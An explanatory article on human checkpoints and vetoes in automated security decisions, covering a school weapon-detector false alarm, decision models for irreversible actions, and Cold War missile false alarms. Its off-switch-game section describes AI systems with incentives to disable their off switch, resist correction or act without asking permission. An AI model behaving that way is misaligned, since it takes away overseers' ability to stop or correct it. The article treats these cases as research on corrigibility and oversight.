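# Automated intelligence and security decisions without human checkpoints, and the case for keeping a person able to halt irreversible actions

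## Checkpoints and irreversible actions

In an automated security decision, software assesses whether a person, object or event is a threat and, in some systems, acts on that assessment. Missile-defence systems fire interceptors, network-protection software disconnects computers from the rest of an organisation, and border systems flag travellers for questioning. A person may review the case before anything happens, only afterwards, or not at all. Much of the policy debate concerns where to place a human checkpoint, a point at which an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. Supporters of checkpoints worry about machine errors that nobody can correct later. Critics answer that waiting for a person can lead to deaths, and that a reviewer who is hurried or defers to the machine adds little protection.

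### One alert under four designs

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who might be holding a gun. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary surveillance cameras for objects that resemble firearms. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two district safety officials and a police representative looked at the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had seen the alert but missed the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, and officers handcuffed and searched the student. WMAR-2 News reported that only after that did several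 officers study the picture together and conclude that it looked more like a bag.

Under the district's written procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert the software raises, and only validated alerts go to the police. If no reviewer responds, the police receive no alert, which is dangerous if the object is a rifle rather than a bag.

A veto window reverses that default, so the software would call the police after a set interval unless a reviewer stopped it. The Kenwood reviewers needed between one and two minutes, so they could have prevented the call with a three-minute window but not with a thirty-second one.

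Under after-the-fact review, the police set out at once and people examine the image later. The same product can work in nearly this way. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described a platform that verifies a detection and then automatically locks doors, sends alerts and notifies law enforcement. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, argued in the article that the automated response determines whether people live or die. Fraser was selling the product, but lost minutes are a real concern wherever a threat develops faster than a person can review it.

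Without review, nobody compares the alert with what the police found unless somebody complains. The student on the ground is no worse off than under later review, but the next student is at greater risk because nobody learns that the detector's settings need changing.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements come largely from the debate on weapons. A person is in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they supervise the system and can intervene, and out of the loop if the system runs without either. Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons along these lines in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes much the same usage in the American military debate.

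The labels do not mean the same thing in every document. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compared them with the terms in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch instead counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

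| Design | Position of the person | If nobody responds | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | In the loop | The machine does not act | Whether this action happens |
| Veto window | On the loop | The machine acts when the window closes | Whether this action happens, until the window closes |
| After-the-fact review | Out of the loop | The machine has already acted | Repair in this case, and the handling of later ones |
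| No review | Out of the loop | The machine has already acted | Nothing, unless somebody complains |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person's involvement is constitutive, and the person works as a gate. If it would, and the person can only prevent, modify or override the result, the involvement is corrective, and the person works as a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between approval and the veto window, although a widely used scale of automation puts them on neighbouring steps, as if the second merely gave the machine a little more authority. In practice, a reviewer who is asleep, overloaded or cut off blocks the action when approval is required but permits it when there is only a veto window.

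Baum and Laux count someone who audits logs every week as on the loop, in an "asynchronous" mode, because the audit can correct the system's future behaviour. The older weapons usage would put that person out of the loop, which is more accurate from the standpoint of someone who has already suffered a wrong action. The important distinction under either usage is whether somebody can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long the interval. If a batch of decisions waits overnight for a reviewer, a person can still stop them. Baum and Laux add a further mode, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them as they see how it behaves. For example, an emergency brake on a self-driving car acts too fast for anyone to veto, but people can adjust the distance at which it triggers.

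Whether a person is a gate depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers were a gate on the official route from the software to the police, but not on the armed response. Fifteen people had received the alert, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, and the district sent it to administrators such as the principal only for awareness. The reviewers made the right decision, to cancel the alert, in two minutes. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that a user who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal's call bypassed the reviewers and opened a second route to the armed response, which made their decision irrelevant.

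An approval gate can also fail when nobody bypasses it. A person who must approve every case, but does so without judging any of them, is still constitutive in the causal sense. Baum and Laux do not count this as oversight, which they define as requiring systematic preparation and a real ability to monitor and intervene. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may therefore give more protection than someone who approves every case without judging it.

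### What cannot be undone

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo in the time and at the cost available. This definition is deliberately relative to the actor, the time limit and the cost. A bank can lift a freeze on an account, but the customer cannot. Reconnecting a hospital's server after a day may be soon enough for the billing office but too late for a patient who needed the records that night. A company may be able to rebuild a deleted database from paper files, but only at a cost that would bankrupt it.

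Writers often leave these conditions unstated. The literature review *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* found that researchers use "irreversible" both for a final end and for changes that are irreversible only on a given scale of time or space. It also found that 74.7% of the analysed articles that used the terms substantively did not explicitly define them.

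In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues that a useful concept of irreversibility has to pick out changes that are lasting, for the worse and large enough to matter. Otherwise everything would count as irreversible, because time runs one way and even an afternoon spent on tennis can't be recovered. He notes that the more narrowly an act is described, the more irreversible it looks. He also suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, based on how much it would cost to reverse an effect.

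To place an action on that continuum it helps to keep restoration apart from compensation. Restoration puts things back as they were. Compensation makes up for a harm that remains. Four wrong actions, each based on a mistaken assessment of a threat, illustrate the range:

- **A frozen bank account.** The bank can return the whole balance within minutes of finding the mistake. Missed rent or unpaid wages are harder to repair, and they accumulate the longer the freeze lasts.
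- **A week's detention.** The authorities can release the detainee and clear the record, and an employer may give the job back. Nobody can return the week, for which a court can only award money.
- **A leaked file.** Deleting the original does not retrieve the copies. If the file held passwords, changing them removes most of the danger, but a medical history has no such remedy.
- **An air strike.** Builders can replace a house. The dead are beyond restoration, and payments to their relatives are compensation only.

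The recoverable share is the part of the harm from a wrong action that later review can undo. It is high for a short account freeze and close to zero for a lethal strike. At Kenwood, the officers removed the student's handcuffs once they found no weapon, but his grandfather told The Banner the following month that the student was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that four students, including him, sued in November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the use of the system until the district and police introduce adequate verification and training. The damages would compensate them and the order would protect other people, but neither would undo the harm already done.

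Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done is not enough. One reason it may not be enough, given in the 2008 essay, is that people do not value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, so no payment can replace what they lost. A large compensation fund therefore does not make a lethal error reversible.

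### Losses and closed options

Sunstein's essay describes two senses of irreversibility that bear directly on checkpoints. In one, an action is irreversible if what it destroyed is impossible or extremely difficult to restore. Irreversibility in this sense makes a harm more serious but matters little by itself. For example, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but no one creates a safety regime to prevent it.

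The other sense comes from the economics of investment. A firm that sinks money into a project it cannot resell gives up the chance to wait for better information, and that chance had value even if the project turns out well. Sunstein traces the environmental version to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. Only preserving the forest would let the officials change their minds later. Fisher later set out the conditions under which the reversible choice has extra value, known as option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, concludes that regulators in this position should pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later.

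An action can be irreversible in one sense but not the other. Suppose security software wipes an infected laptop that has a full backup. The owner loses almost nothing, but the wipe may destroy the traces that investigators needed to find the intruder. Isolating the laptop from the network would have stopped the infection from spreading and left time to decide whether to wipe it.

A checkpoint involves the same kind of trade-off. The operator accepts a delay to keep the choice open while a person reviews it. Under Fisher's second condition, the delay is worthwhile only if the review can reduce the uncertainty. A reviewer who sees the same score as the machine, with no further evidence and no time to seek any, adds very little to justify the delay.

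The argument also does not automatically favour waiting, because irreversible losses can lie on all sides of a decision, as Sunstein stresses. In his example, cutting fossil-fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. A crew that holds back an interceptor while checking a radar track may leave a city undefended, and the deaths that follow are as permanent as those from shooting down an airliner by mistake.

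### Four quantities to compare

The same four quantities matter when choosing a design for nuclear warning centres, air-defence batteries and software agents, though these have little in common technically. The quantities are how often the machine is wrong, how often people catch the error, what they can recover afterwards, and what is lost by waiting.

One kind of machine error is the false positive, in which the system flags something harmless as a threat. The number of false positives for each real threat depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines. Suppose a detector scans a million people, ten of whom carry guns, and wrongly flags one unarmed person in a thousand. It will raise about a thousand false alarms and at most ten true ones, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of unarmed people.

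The Baltimore figures follow a similar pattern. Matthews reports that Maryland's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would yield about 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four that required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, which overstates the evidence because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that did merit a closer look. Systems can also miss real weapons. A student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. No court has yet decided the claim.

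The catch rate is the proportion of the machine's wrong recommendations that a human reviewer stops. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and passed it on, but the district's reviewers cancelled it, so one of two layers of people caught the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, lowers the rate. It is a plausible risk when software attaches a high probability to its guess. According to the lawsuit, the software at Kenwood put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Experiments have measured the effect of automation bias, and its size varies with the task and setting.

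The recoverable share is how much people can recover afterwards, and it determines how much after-the-fact review can achieve. The remaining quantity, delay cost, is the expected harm from waiting for a human decision. It depends on how likely the threat is to be real and how much damage a real threat would do during the wait. Two minutes of review did no harm at Kenwood, where there was no gun. If there had been a gunman in the building, the same review would have delayed the call to the police by two minutes.

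## When a human veto is worth its delay

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it makes sense to delay an irreversible decision in order to learn more. They wrote about forests and roads, but the same reasoning helps in deciding whether to freeze an account or order an air strike.

### Waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that conventional cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation in choices like the one about the redwood forest. It compares the expected benefits of development with those of permanent preservation, which leaves out the chance to decide again with better information. Henry (1974) made a similar argument in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* about a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose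 the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving the forest is worth 320 and developing it later is worth 140. If it does not, preserving it is worth only 60 and developing it is still worth 140. Officials who commit today must choose one course for both possibilities, while those who wait can preserve the forest if the information is there and develop it if not. The quasi-option value is the amount by which the expected benefit of waiting exceeds that of the better choice available today.

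A security team deciding whether to act on a suspected threat can do the same arithmetic. Suppose acting gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3, while doing nothing is worth zero. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Now suppose the team can wait to learn whether the action is right, and waiting loses 2. It will then act only in the good cases, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. But if the team can fully undo a wrong action and lose only 1, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7, which is better than waiting.

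In this example, learning whether a case is bad before acting avoids a loss of 20 in three cases out of ten, so it is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 6. An investigation that causes a loss of 2 and identifies only some of the bad cases must identify more than a third of them to be worthwhile. A delay can be justified even if the action is partly reversible. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from undoing a mistake reaches almost 7, well below the full loss of 20.

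Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that a firm should commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime. In the security example, deferring loses 2 and the information is worth 6, so the team should wait.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Its practical importance is also hard to establish. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. Similarly, a poor estimate of the damage from an error could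 distort a decision about checkpoints more than leaving out option value would.

### A checkpoint compared with later review

In the forest example, waiting reveals the truth. A checkpoint yields only a person's judgement, which may be wrong. It also competes with after-the-fact review, which can correct some errors without delaying anything. The following model puts these considerations together. It is an illustration constructed for this comparison, not a result from the literature. For each action that the machine proposes, let

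- *q* be the chance that the action is wrong,
- *L* the loss from a wrong action if nobody repairs any of it,
- *r* the recoverable share of that loss,
- *h* the catch rate at the checkpoint,
- *f* the rate at which the reviewer vetoes actions that were right,
- *M* the cost of one such wrongful veto, and
- *D* the delay cost.

With after-the-fact review alone, the expected loss is q·(1 − r)·L. With a checkpoint, the reviewer stops a share h of the wrong actions and later review repairs what it can of the rest, which leaves q·(1 − h)·(1 − r)·L. The checkpoint also adds the delay cost and, when the machine is right, the occasional wrongful veto. It is the better design when

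q·h·(1 − r)·L > D + (1 − q)·f·M

The left side is the unrecoverable harm that the checkpoint prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. In the table, q = 0.10, L = 100, f = 0.02 and M = 20, and the other quantities vary.

| Proposed action | r | h | D | Harm prevented | Cost of checkpoint | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversible | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.36 | After-the-fact review |
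| Irreversible | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | Checkpoint |
| Irreversible, with a reviewer who approves nearly everything | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.36 | After-the-fact review |
| Irreversible and urgent | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10.36 | After-the-fact review |

If the reviewer catches half of the errors and the delay cost is 1, the checkpoint is worthwhile only if later review could recover less than about 73% of the harm. If the action is wholly irreversible, the reviewer has to catch about 14% of the errors for the checkpoint to be worthwhile. It is therefore important to measure how many errors reviewers catch, because assigning a reviewer doesn't by itself show that a checkpoint is worthwhile.

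The urgent case counts against checkpoints, because adding one would cause a larger loss (10.36) than even a reviewer who caught every error could prevent (10). Missile defence is the clearest example of a decision where delay does this much harm. After-the-fact review recovers nothing here, since r = 0, and is the better option only because it avoids the loss a checkpoint would cause.

The chance of error, q, differs from the rate at which the machine misjudges harmless cases. The hypothetical weapon detector in the previous section rarely flagged an unarmed person, yet its q was about 0.99. At that q, a checkpoint that catches half the errors prevents a loss of about 2.5, even when later review can undo 95% of the harm, while its delay causes a loss of about 1. When real threats are rare, it can make sense to review even fairly reversible measures in advance, as long as the delay does little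 harm.

The model assumes that all the harms fit on one scale, which is doubtful when one of them is a death. It also assumes that the operator knows the quantities and that they stay fixed, but a reviewer with more time will usually catch more errors, so h and D rise together. It further assumes that later review works equally well with or without a checkpoint, and that developers do not become careless because they expect a reviewer to correct the machine. The inequality compares only two ways of acting on the machine's proposals, so it does not show whether anyone should use the machine at all, and it leaves out threats that the machine never flags.

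If the reviewer is absent and the action needs approval, nothing goes ahead, so h and f both equal 1. If delaying an irreversible action causes a loss of 1, the checkpoint prevents a loss of 10 but causes a total loss of 19. Under a veto window, the action goes ahead after the delay, so both rates are zero and the only loss is 1, from the delay. In this example, requiring approval is therefore worse for an unattended system, but it becomes better once a wrong action causes a loss of more than 180.

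### The off-switch game

So far, the designer has decided whether the machine asks for approval. But a sufficiently capable machine might be able to act without asking, or disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when such a machine would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

A machine that pursues a fixed objective cannot achieve it once somebody has switched the machine off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Disabling the off switch therefore improves the machine's expected result.

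In the game, a robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure how much the action is worth to her. She knows whether she wants the action, though she cannot write down all her preferences as instructions.

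*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosophical critique of the result, illustrates it with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Given what Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts only if she would benefit. This happens in 60% of cases, where the average value is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

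Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse for the robot than its other options. Rational here means that she permits the action only when it benefits her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad, because her choice shows which it is. If she pressed the off switch at random, her choice would carry no information and the robot would have no positive incentive to wait.

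The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If Rob puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than acting. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then know too little about what people want to be useful.

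### Human error and unequal knowledge

Neth supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob's gain of 0.5 disappears and he does better to book without asking.

The checkpoint inequality gives the same threshold and helps explain why it is so low. Alice would dislike the hotel in only one case in ten, and she would lose 5 on average from an unwanted booking but 45 from a wrongful refusal. If she would lose 100 from an unwanted booking, Rob should keep asking her as long as fewer than about 20% of her answers are misleading. A larger loss can therefore justify consulting a much less reliable person, provided the machine has estimated the loss correctly.

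*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error by using the chance that the human chooses wrongly when the action is good and when it is bad. Comparing the paper's expected values for acting and waiting gives the checkpoint inequality for the special case in which nothing is recoverable and delay causes no loss, which explains the agreement above.

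Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a narrower model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived an exact limit for that model. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives when

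|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Doubling the robot's uncertainty quadruples the range in which it should defer to a human, and doubling β, the human's tendency to err, halves that range. The assumption that people make fewer errors when more is at stake is generous for security work, where a reviewer may have the least time in those cases.

The machine may also have the wrong beliefs about people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that designers should expect errors in the first version of an advanced system and want it to accept human redirection anyway. In the game, which belongs to the wider framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine's deference depends on beliefs that may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Carey's conclusion as a warning that a machine with wrong assumptions about human values or rationality can still resist correction.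 Neth gives the example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan and thinks a refusal would probably be a mistake, it goes ahead without asking, although people would want a veto over exactly this kind of decision.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relaxed the assumptions that the game lasts only one round and that asking the human has no drawback. One of their examples has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the harmful action and the human orders a shutdown, the robot does better to skip that round and propose the other action next rather than shut down, because a shutdown would forfeit the 99 remaining rounds. When questions take up the human's time, the best robot also stops asking about every small step. A household assistant that asked permission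 before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models people with limited rationality and messages that carry a penalty for sending. It still finds that a machine will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The other results show that this uncertainty alone is not enough to make the machine defer.

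Even a fully rational person may be a poor judge if the machine has information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrated this with a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant does not, but it knows whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

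| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant then acts alone when failure would be mild and lets the user decide when failure would crash the computer.

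If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, she could make every decision without any loss of value. Partial improvements are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which the assistant defers less often when the user has more information or when it can send her more messages. A checkpoint reviewer who sees only part of the assistant's evidence may therefore not add much, and seeing slightly more does not always help.

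A restraint that works for one machine alone can also fail when several run together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two software agents each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. If the other agent were switched off, each would slightly prefer to ask the manager, with an expected value of 0.49 against 0.48 for launching without asking. When both are running, each expects its own campaign to do well and the other to lose money, so an agent that waits risks having the manager approve only the other campaign. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking. By their own estimates, they could expect about 0.4 each if both waited, but they get −0.1 and 0.1 by launching.

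### When inaction is irreversible

Critics of checkpoints can object that waiting may also be irreversible, as with the crew that holds back an interceptor. The OECD chapter discusses this problem in climate policy. Some people favour postponing action because climate science is advancing quickly and money spent on controls may be unrecoverable. But warming continues during the delay, and its damage may also be permanent. The chapter calls these "two irreversibilities" and concludes that the decision must account for both.

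In the checkpoint model, irreversible harm from inaction belongs in D, so the objection changes the numbers but not the method. It is also a reason to consider temporary measures that reduce the harm during the wait, such as isolating an infected laptop before deciding whether to wipe it. Suppose the delay would cause a loss of 10, as in the urgent case, but a temporary measure reduces that to 2 while adding a loss of 1. The checkpoint's total loss is then 3.36, which is less than the loss of 5 it prevents, so it is worthwhile again.

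Bernanke's rule suggests that the review should continue as long as another minute brings information worth more than the harm from that minute's delay. If severe harm would arrive within seconds and no temporary measure is available, there may be no time for review. People then have to exercise their judgement before the system runs, by setting limits on what it may do.

### When stopping does harm

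A veto can also be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not understand a fault or respond to it sensibly.

The example supports keeping the switch away from the toddler, but a parent or a remote operator might still use it well. A harder problem is that the game sets the value of switching off at zero. A car that loses power in fast traffic is in serious danger, and a half-finished software update may leave a computer unusable. Interrupting an action partway through therefore needs its own estimate of harm, separate from the estimate for refusing permission before it begins.

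Designers can reduce that harm by giving the machine a safe way to stop, such as having the car pull over first. They can also give people more precise commands. In their game, Freedman and Gleave add a "wait" response that blocks the proposed action but leaves the robot on. The robot in the 100-round example then has no reason to ignore the human, because she can reject one proposal without ending all its future work. Someone must still have the legal power to give such commands.

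### When one loss outweighs everything else

If the possible loss is large enough, a checkpoint seems justified even when the reviewer approves nearly everything. Suppose a wrong irreversible action would cause a loss of a billion, the chance of error is one in a million, and the reviewer catches one error in twenty. The checkpoint still prevents an expected loss of 50, far more than the ordinary costs in the table.

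However, a wrongful veto may be catastrophic too. If it lets a missile through to a city, M may be as large as L. When the two are equal, nothing is recoverable and the delay cost is negligible, the size of the loss cancels out and the inequality becomes

q·h > (1 − q)·f

At q = 0.10, the reviewer has to veto wrong actions at more than nine times the rate of right ones, however many lives are at stake. A reviewer who stops 2% of the right actions easily meets this standard by stopping 50% of the wrong ones, but not by stopping only 5%.

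Often nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. The OECD chapter argues that waiting can still be valuable if it reveals something about the odds. However, a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome won't necessarily ask a person before acting. Neth points out that it may avoid information, because it also gives extra weight to the risk that the information is misleading.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes ranking a machine's goals so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. Deferring to people and preserving access to the off switch rank above the reward for completing the task. The paper proves that such a machine defers in a single-round game even when it and the human have different information. For longer tasks, it gives an upper limit on the chance of a safety violation, even if the machine has learned its goals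 imperfectly. The ranking keeps even a large expected reward from outweighing the human veto. However, in an urgent case, the machine would keep waiting for a person even when the delay did more harm than the action could.

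## Nuclear warning and launch

A nuclear launch risks the largest irreversible loss, and the decision must be made within minutes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and possibly less for one fired from a submarine. During the Cold War, computers on both sides reported incoming missiles, and people decided whether to believe the warnings.

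### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, collected data from all the warning satellites and radars and sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data straight to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's analysis against the sensor data.

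When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a missile display conference. They could follow it with a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders, and then a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 display conferences on possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences. None concerned a real attack, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

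On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

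According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), attack-simulation software being used to test NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the regular display. The incident is usually blamed instead on a technician loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

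Only the president could have ordered a launch, and the officers never convened the conference that would have brought him in. Ten fighters did take off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, but Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had the official reports, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

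In former CIA director Robert Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call reporting some 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this episode to November 1979, but the hour and the jump in numbers fit the next alarm at least as well.

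At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. NORAD told SAC that no sensor had detected a launch, but the displays kept showing false counts. SAC's showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 200 missiles and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

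Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alarm lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, Pacific Command responded to the conference by launching its airborne command post.

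Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He sees no reasonable explanation for the conference, because NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes before it began.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of what their computer was sending. On 6 June, while they were running the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, the false counts returned and SAC's crews started their engines again. Software installed after the first alarm to catch a repeat did not stop the second.

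Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. The congressional auditor, GAO (1985), later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It said the repairs, which covered the chip, the test procedures and a test facility, cost over $16 million.

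Human approval worked much better for launching missiles than for raising the alert. The SAC duty officer was also in the loop, but he was instructed to alert the bombers upon any indication of attack, so he had little to judge. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before raising the alert. Podvig takes the episode as evidence that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because officers gave so much weight to a display that their other evidence contradicted. An AI-generated display might be even harder to dismiss if nobody at NORAD could explain how the AI had reached its assessment.

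There is a good argument for starting the bombers' engines anyway. Bombers that can take off quickly are harder to destroy on the ground, which makes waiting less dangerous, and the crews can switch the engines off again. But the adversary's reaction may be harder to reverse. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, and a US defence official would not rule it out. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that officials might have gone further if the same fault had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

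### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command there, checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet ground radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and that the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. They suspect that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, at an angle that occurs near the autumn equinox.

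Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reached that judgement less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that radar operators had told him they had registered no missiles, although the rules required him to rely on the computer. Their report was weaker evidence than it sounds, because ground radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes into the flight. The operators would probably have seen nothing that early in a real attack either.

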